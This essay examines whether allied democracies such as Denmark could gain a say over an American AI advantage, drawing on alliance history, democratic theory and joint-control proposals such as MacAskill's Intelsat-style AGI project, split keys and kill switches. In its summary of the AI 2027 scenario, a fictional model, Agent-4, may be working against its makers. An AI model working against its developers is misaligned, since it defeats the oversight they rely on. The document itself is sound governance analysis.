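Joe Biden consulted the allies before deciding to withdraw from Afghanistan. In March 2021 his secretary of state, Antony Blinken, met NATO foreign ministers in Brussels. According to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril* (2021), Blinken reported back that they wanted to use the withdrawal as leverage for a political settlement. Senior American generals favoured keeping about 2,500 troops in the country. In April Biden decided to withdraw them all without conditions, and NATO agreed the same day to leave as well. Moving the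 deadline from May to September gave allied troops more time to get out, but the American forces needed that time too. After Kabul fell in August, Britain and France asked Biden to extend the evacuation beyond 31 August, and he refused.

The withdrawal from Afghanistan counts against Risse's theory. The Biden administration followed the norm of consultation, and the allies had powerful friends inside the American government. They also provided about 7,000 of the roughly 9,600 troops in NATO's mission. But those troops depended on American air power and logistics, and when the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, looked for other countries willing to stay, he found almost none.

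The realist explanation fits better, since Biden had firm views and needed nothing from the allies to leave. Leaving is admittedly the easiest military decision to take alone, and allies usually have more to withhold when a president wants to start a military operation. But a cyberattack that an American model ran from Texas, using American intelligence, might require almost as little from allies as leaving did.

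### Why influence is hard to count

Counting requests and concessions would miss some of the allies' successes. Suppose an American planner deletes the attack on the drone factories from a first draft because Norway would be furious. Norway never hears of the plan, so a historian finds no request or concession. Risse instead searches internal records for officials who mention how allies would react. This can reveal hidden influence, but it can also exaggerate it, because an official who dislikes a plan for other reasons may cite the allies to win the argument.

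The same tally would also include successes that the allies had not caused. If Britain asks for restraint and Truman already wants it, the request changes nothing. To tell the difference, a researcher has to know what Washington wanted before it heard from the allies. The proposal to chase aircraft into Manchuria is unusually good evidence because American officials favoured it first and dropped it after the allies objected. Katzenstein (1996) reports in *The Culture of National Security*, where Risse's essay on NATO first appeared, that realist critics considered such work unfalsifiable and fitted to events after the fact. The best reply to these critics is cases that clearly show what Washington wanted before and after the allies spoke, but such cases are rare.

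Allies also anticipate Washington's reactions, and a government that expects a refusal may never ask, so its record overstates its influence. Most of the famous successes are British or West German, which makes them a poor guide to what Denmark or Portugal could achieve. Risse also relied on archives that opened decades after the events. If an American president used an AI model in a covert operation next year, Danish voters might wait just as long to learn whether their government had objected, or had even known.

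## The case that allied citizens would live under a power they do not control

When an ally wins an argument in Washington, it does so through its ministers and diplomats. A Danish voter can punish a Danish minister for staying silent about an American cyberattack, but has no way to punish the president who ordered it. Political philosophers have developed relevant arguments about power across borders, although they mostly had immigration, trade or war in mind rather than AI.

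The moral case starts with what an American AI advantage could do to people abroad. It could decide whether Denmark's power grid survives a cyberwar. It could end much of Danes' privacy, since Amodei warns that AI could analyse widely available information and infer the innermost details of every citizen's life. It could also affect how rich they are. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns of a global "intelligence divide" if a few countries and companies hold the most capable systems. An American president, American officials and the managers of a few American companies would hold this power, and Danes can neither elect nor remove any of them. Elections make power democratic only for people who can take part in them, so American democracy does not make this power democratic for Danes.

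The last step needs more support. German energy policy also affects Danes, but few of them demand a vote in Germany. To show that Danes lack a say they are owed, the argument needs a principle for deciding who should have a say in which decisions.

### A say for everyone affected

People mostly vote with those who live near them. Robert Goodin argues in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024) that they do so because neighbours used to be the people whose actions mattered most to one another. Neighbours dealt with each other often, on many subjects and with serious consequences, and could be fairly sure they would do so again. Distance was always a rough guide to who would have such dealings, and Goodin thinks it has become a poor one, because states now wage war and dump farm surpluses far from home. By this reasoning, distant people who are seriously affected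 by a state's policies should have a vote for the same reasons that neighbours do. Philosophers call this the all-affected principle.

Under this principle, a Dane's claim to a say over American AI depends on how the US government uses it. If the government uses AI to choose whose taxes to audit, a voter in Ohio has more at stake than a Dane. If it uses AI against Russian ships in the Baltic, the Dane, unlike the Ohioan, lives within range of the retaliation. The Dane would then have a claim to a say, possibly a stronger one than the Ohioan's.

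Goodin would rather not weight votes this way, partly because people would exaggerate their stakes. He proposes a higher tier of government with limited powers, while existing states would keep control of local matters. Everyone affected by another state's actions would have one vote for representatives in the new body. He argues that equal votes are fair if the body handles enough different subjects for people's stakes to roughly even out. An assembly that dealt only with military AI would probably fail this test, because Estonians would have more at stake than the Portuguese in nearly every vote.

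A superpower affects almost everybody, so the all-affected principle might give the whole world a vote. Goodin accepts that it would greatly enlarge electorates. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that his expansive reading is the only coherent one, but that the principle then cannot draw boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose. It gives no reason to limit the vote to a coalition of democracies, since Kenyans could claim one as well.

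The next chapter in Fung and Gray narrows the principle to essential interests, meaning people's ability to develop their capacities and govern their own lives. It also allows for influence by means other than voting, such as legal standing, protest and representation by advocacy groups. Under this version, a Dane whose medical records an American agency had collected might get the right to sue, but a Danish software firm that lost customers to an American rival would get nothing. This is easier to defend than a world electorate, but it would give Danes much less than a say over the president's actions.

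In *Global democracy* (2010), Goodin points out that within countries, limits on a ruler's arbitrary power and ways to hold the ruler accountable came long before everyone could vote. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes something closer to these early steps. It would give "affected parties" supervisory rights and subject major decisions about AI governance to multilateral review, while leaving the leading developers responsible for assessing the risks of their models.

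### A say for everyone coerced

Fewer people have a claim to a say if the claim depends on being coerced. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that coercion always invades a person's independence because it subjects one person to another's will. States coerce people by force, as when border guards hold someone back, and by threatening punishment. A democrat must therefore justify the state's power to everyone it coerces, and those people must be able to take part in the decision as free equals. Border guards coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so Abizadeh concludes that foreigners should have a say in border policy.

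A people cannot settle who belongs to it by voting, because it would first have to know who may vote. Abizadeh concludes that democratic theory therefore sets no limit in advance on whom a state must answer to. This challenges the usual reply that a democracy answers only to its own people.

Abizadeh also distinguishes between a power that people would have reason to accept and one they help to control. Supporters of an American lead mostly argue that Danes would have reason to accept it, since it would keep them safer than a Chinese lead. But an enlightened autocrat could defend his edicts in the same way, and Abizadeh thinks democracy requires actual participation.

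Abizadeh's principle clearly covers an American whose government uses AI to enforce the law. It also covers a Dane in some cases, because a Danish company that resells American chips must obey American export rules. But it fits the attack on the drone factories badly, because the attack coerces people in the hostile state. If that state retaliates against Copenhagen, then it, rather than America, is coercing Danes. Under the principle, the enemy's citizens therefore seem to have a better claim to take part in the decision than allied citizens do, which few people would accept. The principle also fits surveillance badly, since an agency that secretly reads a Dane's messages takes away none of her options until somebody uses what it has learned.

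Defenders of an American lead can add that protecting people does not coerce them, since a model that repairs the software of Danish hospitals forces nobody to do anything. David Miller draws a related distinction in his reply to Abizadeh, *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010). He argues that preventing someone from doing a thing may restrict their freedom without undermining their autonomy, and that being prevented gives them no right to take part in the decision. By this reasoning, Washington could refuse Danes a model without having to give them a vote on the refusal.

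The defence is weaker when a refusal comes with a demand. If Washington told Denmark to drop a tax on American technology companies or lose access to the model, it would be using a threat to change a Danish decision. The threat would work better the more heavily Danish hospitals relied on American protection.

### Freedom from domination

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party), thinks that a power can make people unfree even if its holder never threatens them. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, he argues that a person is free in a choice only if nobody else can interfere in it without that person's permission or control. A kind colonial government might protect its subjects well, but it would still dominate them, because nothing would force it to stay kind. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the same idea of freedom to AI.

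As a practical test, Pettit suggests asking whether individuals can look others in the eye without fear or deference. For states, he asks whether their representatives can talk straight to one another. No country should have to sound like a supplicant or be entitled to sound like a master. States matter here because of the people in them. Citizens no longer fully control their government when an outside power can dominate it.

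Even if the United States never used AI against Denmark, Danish ministers might soften a speech or abandon a law because they feared what the United States could do. Danish voters would then have lost some control over their own government. The ministers have some grounds for this fear, because in January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, refused to rule out military or economic force to gain control of Greenland, which belongs to the Danish kingdom.

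Pettit thinks freedom requires that citizens can force their government to act on terms they set. Americans can use courts, Congress and elections to do this. Those institutions could fail, and Amodei fears that AI could help someone bypass them, in which case Americans would live under domination too. But Danes have no comparable means of controlling the US government even when those institutions work.

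Pettit wants an international order that marks out a set of choices every people can make without outside interference, and he thinks weaker states may need to combine against stronger ones. He does not propose giving Danes a vote in American elections. His proposal is closer than a world electorate to what allied governments might ask for.

Pettit's theory may count too many people as unfree, however. For decades the United States has been able to destroy Denmark, and Danes do not seem notably unfree. A defender of Pettit can answer that it matters how much a state would lose by using its power. A nuclear threat against an ally would be public and would probably wreck the alliance. Pettit also counts deception and manipulation as interference, and AI might make those easy and hard to detect. If it does, an AI advantage would increase domination even if it added little to the physical damage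 the United States could already do.

### Whether allies have consented

Denmark chose to join NATO in 1949 and can leave on a year's notice. Pettit himself distinguishes limits that a people accepts by treaty from limits that outsiders impose. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* similarly argues, against Abizadeh, that state coercion needs democratic legitimation only for those "involuntarily and indefinitely" subject to it. If Danes dislike how the US government uses AI, their own government can withdraw its cooperation.

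But leaving NATO would not free Denmark from American power the way resigning frees an employee from a boss. Denmark would still be within reach of American surveillance and cyber operations, and it would have lost American protection and its place at NATO meetings. Consent is a good justification for what Denmark has agreed to do, such as contributing troops or sharing intelligence, but a much weaker one for American power over Danes, most of which would exist whether they agreed to it or not.

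### Why an ally's claim might be stronger

None of these three principles applies only to allies, and a Kenyan may have as much at stake as a Dane. Pettit holds that only a state that represents its people can object to outside domination in their name. Denmark qualifies, but so do Switzerland and Ireland, which have no alliance with the United States. Dorothea Gädeke argues in *The Domination of States* that anyone who dominates a state also dominates its people, even if the state does not represent them, so every state should have standing to object. Laura Valentini concludes in *Who Should Decide?* (2024) that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle can settle every case.

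An ally's special claim has to come from the alliance itself. If Denmark supplies intelligence for an attack that kills civilians, Danes share responsibility for the deaths. Membership in the alliance may also make them a target. They may have given up alternatives such as Chinese equipment at Washington's request, which leaves them more dependent on American technology. And a coalition that claims to act for democracies claims to act partly for them.

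These are good reasons, but they support a claim to a say in what the allies do together. They apply more clearly to an attack that uses Danish intelligence than to one that uses only American resources. They also concern fairness between partners more than democracy, so a Gulf monarchy that hosted the data centre would have part of the same claim. The people whom the attack hits have the most at stake, yet hardly anyone would let them vote on it. They rely instead on the laws of war, which limit what an attacker may do to them.

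### The allies in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how allied governments could lose track of the world's most important AI project. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By May 2027 the president has seen an early version of its newest model, Agent-3, but America's allies are "out of the loop". OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment. But it defines deployment as release outside the company, so it can use a model internally for months without telling the institute.

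In August the White House gives the other Five Eyes countries useful information and limited access to some copies of Agent-3, hoping for their goodwill in a possible conflict. By September OpenBrain has a better model, Agent-4. The allies learn how far behind they are in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against its makers. They are furious that Washington has "carefully placated" them with "glimpses of obsolete models". European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House responds by creating an oversight committee of company and US government representatives.

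The scenario is an informed guess about the future, and its dates look less likely than they did. By July 2025, its forecasters' median estimate for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was a year and a half later than before. According to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, 2027 was the team's most likely year for superhuman AI but never its median forecast. But the loophole does not depend on the date. Any agreement that covers only models about to reach customers would leave an ally unaware of a model that an American company or agency kept for itself. Danish voters would be even worse off, because they could not hold their ministers responsible for not objecting to a model the ministers did not know about.

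### Whom Anthropic's limits protected

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a company can restrict its own government's use of AI and still leave foreigners mostly unprotected. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude in all legal scenarios. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), Amodei refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company.

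Amodei explained in a statement that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a comprehensive picture of any person's life. In the same statement, he supported using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence", so an agency could have compiled such pictures of Danes without violating Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance.

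There are reasons to treat domestic and foreign surveillance differently. A government that watches its own citizens can arrest its critics and weaken the opposition, and so might escape democratic control altogether. It has less power over people abroad, and democracies need to spy on foreign threats. But these reasons justify watching particular foreigners much more strongly than watching a whole allied population. The loss of privacy that worried Amodei would be as great for Danes as for Americans.

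The limit on autonomous weapons did more for foreigners, because it applied wherever the weapons might be used, and most of the people a faulty system killed in a war abroad would probably be foreign. Amodei nevertheless justified it by the danger to "America's warfighters and civilians". His main objection was that today's models are too unreliable to run such weapons, which he thought might become critical to national defence. Anthropic might lift the limit if reliability and oversight improved enough.

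American law, which gives foreigners abroad few rights, added only a little protection. In 2022 President Biden ordered agencies to take account of the privacy of people of every nationality when they collect communications. His order also let people from approved countries take complaints to a special review court. A president acting alone can revoke such an order, so it is the kind of protection Pettit thinks is not enough.

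The Pentagon rejected both of Anthropic's limits and, as it had threatened, designated the company a supply chain risk. Even if the Pentagon had accepted the limits, Danes would still have been open to AI surveillance, because Anthropic never asked for a surveillance limit that covered them.

The best democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use AI, and that a private company should not overrule them. Americans who dislike the result can vote those officials out, but Danes have no vote in American elections or on Anthropic's board.

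## The case for joint control, and how it could be designed

Danes would have more control over an American AI advantage if their government owned part of the AI or had a vote on its use. Several proposals would arrange this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the philosopher William MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than humans can. His plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is unusually concrete. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI" because it copies many of its rules from Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own communications satellites together.

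MacAskill worries that a single country with AI far more capable than people could become a dictatorship and then rule the world. Members of a coalition would each fear being overpowered by the others, so they would insist on checks. This gives Americans their own reason to want foreign partners involved. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that whoever builds AGI first might become a world government in all but name, which would make it very important who had a vote in the project. This would happen only if AI progress were very fast, lasted a long time and stayed in one place, and nobody knows whether it will.

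### MacAskill's plan

The project's nine founding democracies would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which all supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, because he wants China to join later. Denmark, Norway and France would not be founders either, but they could buy shares and become ordinary members.

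The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that followed the project's rules would receive another 10%, half of it split equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the last 23% in stages, but only countries would get votes. Founders would pay in proportion to their shares. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and at that price the eight smaller founders would owe $150 billion.

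The project would hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to build its models, and members would stop training frontier models outside it. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ operations, the individual calculations a computer does during training. To exceed it, a member would need the project's permission and would have to accept inspections to show that its model could not do much AI research by itself. Allies need this ban because without it, a president who lost a vote could turn to another American model. Even with the ban, the president could probably keep using models that companies trained before the treaty, since the draft restricts only training.

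Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what limits to put in its "model spec", the document that sets out how it should behave. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the bargain behind these rules, in which the United States runs the project day to day and its partners get real influence over a few decisions. MacAskill is tentative about all of this and expects many of the details to be wrong. He wants a plan to exist in case some event suddenly makes politicians want one.

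### How Intelsat worked

The United States could have built the first global satellite network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose partners because it wanted a quick propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing the network on other countries would have been poor propaganda. The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. European governments considered threatening to launch a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

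Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which negotiators based on how much they expected it to use the satellites. They estimated use from international telephone traffic, and Americans made the most calls. The treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Denmark and Norway 0.4% each. The system was expected to cost $200 million, so the American share was $122 million and Norway's was $800,000.

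The governing committee tried to agree unanimously and usually did. If it failed, the United States could settle ordinary matters with its own votes. On fourteen important matters, such as budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it needed another 12.5 points, or 73.5 in all. France and West Germany could not supply these together, since they had 12.2. After 60 days of deadlock, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points for some of these matters. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so with their help the United States could overrule the whole of Europe. Britain, with 8.4, could not quite provide the extra votes alone.

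Later members could take up to 17% of the votes, and the existing members' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share, initially 61%, could therefore never fall below 50.6% (83% of 61%), and nothing could pass without American consent.

In exchange for these terms, the United States had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That treaty, Intelsat (1971), took effect in 1973 and capped the voting share of each governor, as board members were called, at 40%. An important decision now needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of their voting shares. At the cap, the United States needed another 26.7% of the votes to win by the first route. Under the second, it could be outvoted for the first time, because the other governors could pass a measure it opposed unless at least three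 of them sided with it.

The American share of Intelsat kept falling as other countries used the system more. By 1996 it was 19%, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will sometimes accept rules that stop it acting alone, and will even give up a veto. It is much weaker evidence about military power, because Europe's votes on satellite contracts never gave it a say in an American military operation. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, and the 1971 treaty barred Intelsat from selling its specialised services for military purposes.

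In the 1960s, the Europeans could also accept a poor deal and wait for a better one, because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. MacAskill's draft likewise promises a new agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. But if AGI had increased the American lead by then, the allies would be bargaining from a weaker position than when they signed.

### What 52% of the votes would allow

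If every share in MacAskill's project carried a vote, the United States would have 52% of the votes and everyone else 48%. A three-quarters voting rule, which he doesn't propose, would be close to Intelsat's original threshold of 73.5%.

| Votes needed | Extra points the US needs to pass a measure | Points others need to block the US |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | None | Impossible with 48 |
| Two-thirds | 14.7 | More than 33.3 |
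| Three-quarters | 23 | More than 25 |

Under all three rules, the United States can block anything by itself. Under the two-thirds rule, it needs another 14.7 points to pass a proposal. The other eight founders have 15 points together, just enough to pass it, but they could not block it, because the United States could instead get the points from countries that had bought shares. In theory, China alone could supply them.

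The founders' real protection is the separate rule that two-thirds of them must agree to a major decision. With nine founders, any four, such as Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, could block one. However, this rule appears only in MacAskill's description of the plan. His draft treaty leaves it out and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

The omission matters even more because some shares carry no votes. If companies and individuals bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, only 78 points would carry votes, and the American 52 would be exactly two-thirds of them. The American share of votes might also be larger at the start, since others would buy their shares gradually. While only the founders could vote, the United States would have 52 points out of 67, or 78%, enough to pass anything alone even under a three-quarters rule. The treaty could prevent both outcomes by counting unsold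 and non-voting shares in the total, but the draft doesn't mention either.

The list of major decisions also omits much of what a president might do with a finished model. It includes deploying a new model, but not using a deployed model to plan the attack on the drone factories. If the attack counts as an ordinary decision, the United States can approve it with its own votes.

The allies would have the most influence before the first model was deployed. Under the founders' rule, any four could refuse to deploy it until the model spec ruled out attacks of this kind, and they could keep that limit in place as long as they stayed united. If they let the first model be deployed without the limit, the United States could block every later attempt to add one.

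If the United States broke the treaty, the allies could not enforce it by voting. Enforcement is a major decision, which requires a two-thirds majority, and no proposal can reach two-thirds without American votes. The allies would instead need some physical means of stopping the project.

### Kill switches and split keys

MacAskill would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of all nine founders could use. The project would also encrypt each model's weights and give every founder a part, so that unlocking them would require six founders to agree.

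Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a method of splitting a secret number, such as the key that unlocks a file. For a six-of-nine rule, the project would choose a random curve of the form y = a₀ + a₁x + … + a₅x⁵, in which a₀ is the key. Each founder would receive one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve, and therefore the key. With only five, every possible key fits equally well, so a spy who stole five governments' points would learn nothing about the key.

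Splitting the key to a model's weights between allies resembles the dual-key missiles that Britain hosted from the late 1950s, which needed both a British and an American officer to launch them. But a model may run all day after it is unlocked, and a data centre has to decrypt the weights to use them. From then on the split key offers much less protection, because whoever controls the building could try to copy the weights and run the copy without the other government's permission. Chips that kept the weights encrypted and regularly required fresh permission would make this harder, but they would have to withstand tampering by a government with unlimited physical access to them.

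Kill switches have a similar weakness, because the host can cut the cable that carries the signal to stop. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes data centres that would run only while enough countries sent them regular signed messages, so cutting the cable would stop the machines too. If messages from at least four of nine countries were required, it would take any six countries withholding theirs to shut the machines down. The host could still try to remove the mechanism or move the weights to other chips, so the partners might gain only a delay.

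A switch that turns off a whole data centre is also a crude way to object to one operation, because using it to stop the planning of a cyberattack would cut off every hospital and company using the same machines. Canada might use the switch if Washington seized the project, but probably not over one attack on a drone factory. MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept foreign kill switches. He suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own.

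If the United States seized the data centres on its soil, it would have half of the computing power and any weights it had managed to copy. The eight remaining founders would have the other half and eight parts of the key, two more than they need to unlock the model, so they could keep using it without the Americans. This arrangement might deter a seizure better than a kill switch would, since the United States would lose its partners' money and chips without gaining a monopoly. But it would not protect people from whatever the United States did with its copy.

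### Shares in an American company

Bostrom would let ordinary companies develop AGI and let people all over the world buy shares in them, a model he calls open global investment. It would need no treaty or new public money, and would rely on property laws that courts already apply. In his most detailed example, one American company sells shares to individuals, pension funds and foreign governments, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. A Danish pension fund could then vote on who ran the company, even though Danes have no vote in US elections.

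Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than an American government project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. A project that all Americans controlled equally and nobody else controlled at all would score about 0.96, while worldwide share ownership would score perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The improvement is small, and it depends on counting votes that people buy, so a rich Dane would have many votes and a poor one might have none. Bostrom accepts that this is unfair, but thinks the realistic alternatives would give poor people even less influence.

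Foreigners could also own most of the company without controlling it. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, that some shares might carry one vote, some ten and some 1,000. If the founders held 1% of the shares, each carrying 1,000 votes, and foreigners held the other 99%, each carrying one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

Directors might refuse to let the US military use a model for an attack. Bostrom likes that a risky project would need the support of both the company and the government. But the government can pressure a company to agree. The Defense Production Act lets it force a firm to put government orders first, and officials who review foreign investments can restrict foreign shareholders' votes. Bostrom also expects the host government to want full access to the best models for national security. Foreign shareholders would have only legal rights against that government,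 which they would mostly have to defend in American courts.

To reduce the risk of seizure, Bostrom wants the government to promise in laws and treaties not to nationalise the company, and he wants some of the data centres to be abroad, where other governments could seize them in return. He also hopes that rich and influential American shareholders would defend their own property. The system of signed messages is an optional part of his plan, meant to protect investors. Without it, the most that foreign shareholders could realistically expect after a seizure is compensation, which would give them no say over what the government did with the model.

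### A laboratory on the pattern of CERN

Some proposals are modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states fund it together, and each has one vote on its council. If MacAskill's nine founders voted this way, the United States would have one vote in nine and could neither pass nor block anything alone. Allies would much prefer this to the United States holding 52% of the vote, but it would appeal far less to Washington.

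A laboratory on allied soil, with allied staff, would give its members physical control of the models it built. An American president could not send federal agents into a building in Geneva. The Swiss government could still send in its police, because the immunity a treaty gives an international laboratory would be only a legal barrier. Members could reduce that risk by encrypting the weights, splitting the keys among themselves, and keeping copies in several countries.

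The members would control only their own laboratory's models, though. American companies would keep building their own, and Bostrom doubts that any joint project now feasible would be big enough to get well ahead of them. The laboratory would mainly give allies a better exit, in Hirschman's sense, because they would have their own model to switch to. It would give them a say over the American advantage only if the United States joined and closed its own frontier projects. Washington would then be making the same sacrifice that MacAskill asks of it, for far fewer votes than he would give it.

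### Leaks and delay

A joint project gives spies more places to look. Bostrom thinks a laboratory like CERN would be especially hard to protect, because its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. CERN itself avoids the problem because fundamental physics involves few dangerous secrets. MacAskill proposes only nine founding countries, five of which already share intelligence with one another.

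Splitting the keys makes stored weights harder to steal, but spreading the data centres over several countries makes theft easier, because each site that runs the model is another place to steal it from. Better security can reduce this risk but not remove it, since the partners need data centres outside the United States to have any physical control over the project. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on whether one fears seizure by Washington more than theft by China or Russia.

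Delay would be a problem before the project began. Intelsat was quick by the standards of international organisations, but its members still took two years to agree on the interim rules. America leads China in AI by about seven months, so an AI treaty that took two years could come too late. Bostrom's answer is better on this point because foreigners can already buy shares in some AI companies.

Once the project was running, MacAskill's rules would let the United States take ordinary decisions immediately, but only by giving allies no say in them. A compromise could be modelled on Intelsat's 60-day rule. The United States could need the votes of several allies at first and fewer after a deadline, which for a planned cyberattack might be two days. Allies would then have time to object and to win over other members, but a single reluctant government could not delay the operation indefinitely.

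### Whether Washington would agree

The United States would give up control it already has. An administration that opposes global governance of AI is unlikely to let foreign leaders switch off a data centre in Texas. The leading American companies would have to stop their own frontier projects and become contractors, and Bostrom expects them to prefer their independence.

MacAskill replies that he asks little of Washington, which would keep a majority of the votes and a veto over everything, and would gain foreign money and researchers and a secure supply of chips. He also thinks allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build a rival project. He admits that these threats look far-fetched today, but governments might behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. Forethought points out that the United States chose to share its satellite system with little pressure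 from its allies, and that it depends on them more for AI than it did for satellites.

These are reasonable points, but the satellite precedent is less encouraging than it looks. Sharing Intelsat helped the United States gain the influence it wanted in other countries. A president who expected AGI to bring overwhelming military power within a year would have more to lose by sharing it than Kennedy did by sharing satellites. MacAskill's terms are modest partly because they leave most decisions to the United States. The founders' rule and the physical controls would do the most to restrain a determined president, so a president would have the most reason to remove them.

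### Countries left outside

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population. If their project succeeded, they could dominate everyone else much as the United States alone might have done. People in other countries, such as Kenya, would have no more control over these nine governments than over the American government alone.

MacAskill proposes offering outsiders cheap access to models, a share of the profits and a promise that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. To qualify, a country must stop training frontier models of its own, and countries that refuse would lose all trade related to AI. If every country qualified, Kenya would own about 0.06% of the project. The promise on sovereignty would be purely legal, as outsiders such as Kenya would have no kill switch and no part of the key. The members would decide which countries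 still deserved the promise.

Forethought defends a coalition of democracies partly because the United States would never accept a global democracy and might proceed alone if others insisted on one. It also worries that a wider membership could make the project more authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to take part. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters also multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while then including all of humanity multiplies it by a further factor of only about eighty.

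That calculation is a good argument for preferring a coalition to a dictator, but it gives a Kenyan no reason to accept being left out, especially if the founders could easily include a few outsiders. They could, for instance, give some of the keys to countries that own no shares, so that shutting the project down did not depend on the founders alone. Denmark and Norway might ask for the same, since they could buy votes in MacAskill's project but, as non-founders, would have no more physical control over it than Kenya.

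## What allies were told during the Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a nuclear war in which West Europeans would have been among the first to die. Kennedy therefore had strong reason to consult his allies, and his handling of the crisis is a test of whether American presidents do so when the stakes are highest. Risse-Kappen counts the crisis as a success for allied influence, although the allied governments learned of it late.

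### Six days in Washington

On the morning of Sunday 14 October an American U-2 spy plane crossed Cuba in six minutes and took 928 photographs. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA officer who later helped brief the allies, recounts in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972) that by the next afternoon analysts were almost certain the photographs showed Soviet missiles. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, heard on Monday night but let the president sleep and told him on Tuesday morning.

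Kennedy and a small group of advisers, known as the ExComm, then debated in secret for five days. Some, including Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, wanted to bomb the missiles before they were ready to fire. Others preferred a naval blockade, which would keep out further weapons and give Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, time to back down. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, argued on the first day for consulting the allies, since an American attack would put them in danger. The group decided not to consult them. On Saturday 20 October Rusk telephoned Acheson to say that Kennedy had chosen something milder than an air strike.

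Almost nobody in an allied government knew any of this. The main exception was a group of British intelligence officers visiting Washington, who received a formal briefing on Friday 19 October. The Americans assumed the officers had passed the news to London.

Kennedy wrote to Macmillan, the British prime minister, on the night of Sunday 21 October. His telegram, *Kennedy private message on Cuba* (1962), said that "security and speed" had made it essential to take his first decision "on my own responsibility". He hoped they would be in constant touch from then on. Other leaders heard on Monday, in an order that the ExComm had planned hour by hour. Kennedy announced the blockade on television at 7 p.m. Washington time that day, which was midnight in London, Paris and Bonn.

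| Who heard from an American envoy | Local time | Hours before the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Macmillan, London | 12.30 p.m. | 11½ |
| President de Gaulle, Paris | 5 p.m. | 7 |
| Chancellor Adenauer, Bonn | 7 p.m. | 5 |
| NATO council, Paris | 10 p.m. | 2 |
| Prime Minister Diefenbaker, Ottawa | 5 p.m. | 2 |

The allies received advance notice, but most received very little. The Belgian ambassador to NATO left the council meeting with about 20 minutes to alert his government before Kennedy spoke.

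### Acheson's visit to Paris

Kennedy's new ambassador to France was still crossing the Atlantic, so Dean Acheson briefed de Gaulle instead. In a later interview published by the National Security Archive, Acheson recalled that de Gaulle asked whether he had come to inform France of a decision or to consult it about one. Acheson replied that he had come to inform. He added that a blockade left plenty of room for allied advice, because nothing would happen unless Soviet ships tried to break through. The French minutes, the Wilson Center's *Meeting between General Charles de Gaulle and Dean Acheson, Elysee Palace, Paris* (1962), match his account on the main point, recording that de Gaulle called Kennedy's message "a notification and not a consultation".

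Acheson's account and the minutes differ over how warmly de Gaulle took the news. Acheson remembered him promising that France would support Kennedy in every way. In the minutes, de Gaulle does not object, because a threatened country may defend itself, but he wonders whether a blockade will get rid of the missiles already in Cuba. The minutes are probably more reliable, since Acheson was speaking from memory. De Gaulle also expected the Soviets to retaliate in Berlin, where France shared responsibility for the western half of the city with Britain and the United States. Although he foresaw this danger to French soldiers, he did not ask for a part in the decision.

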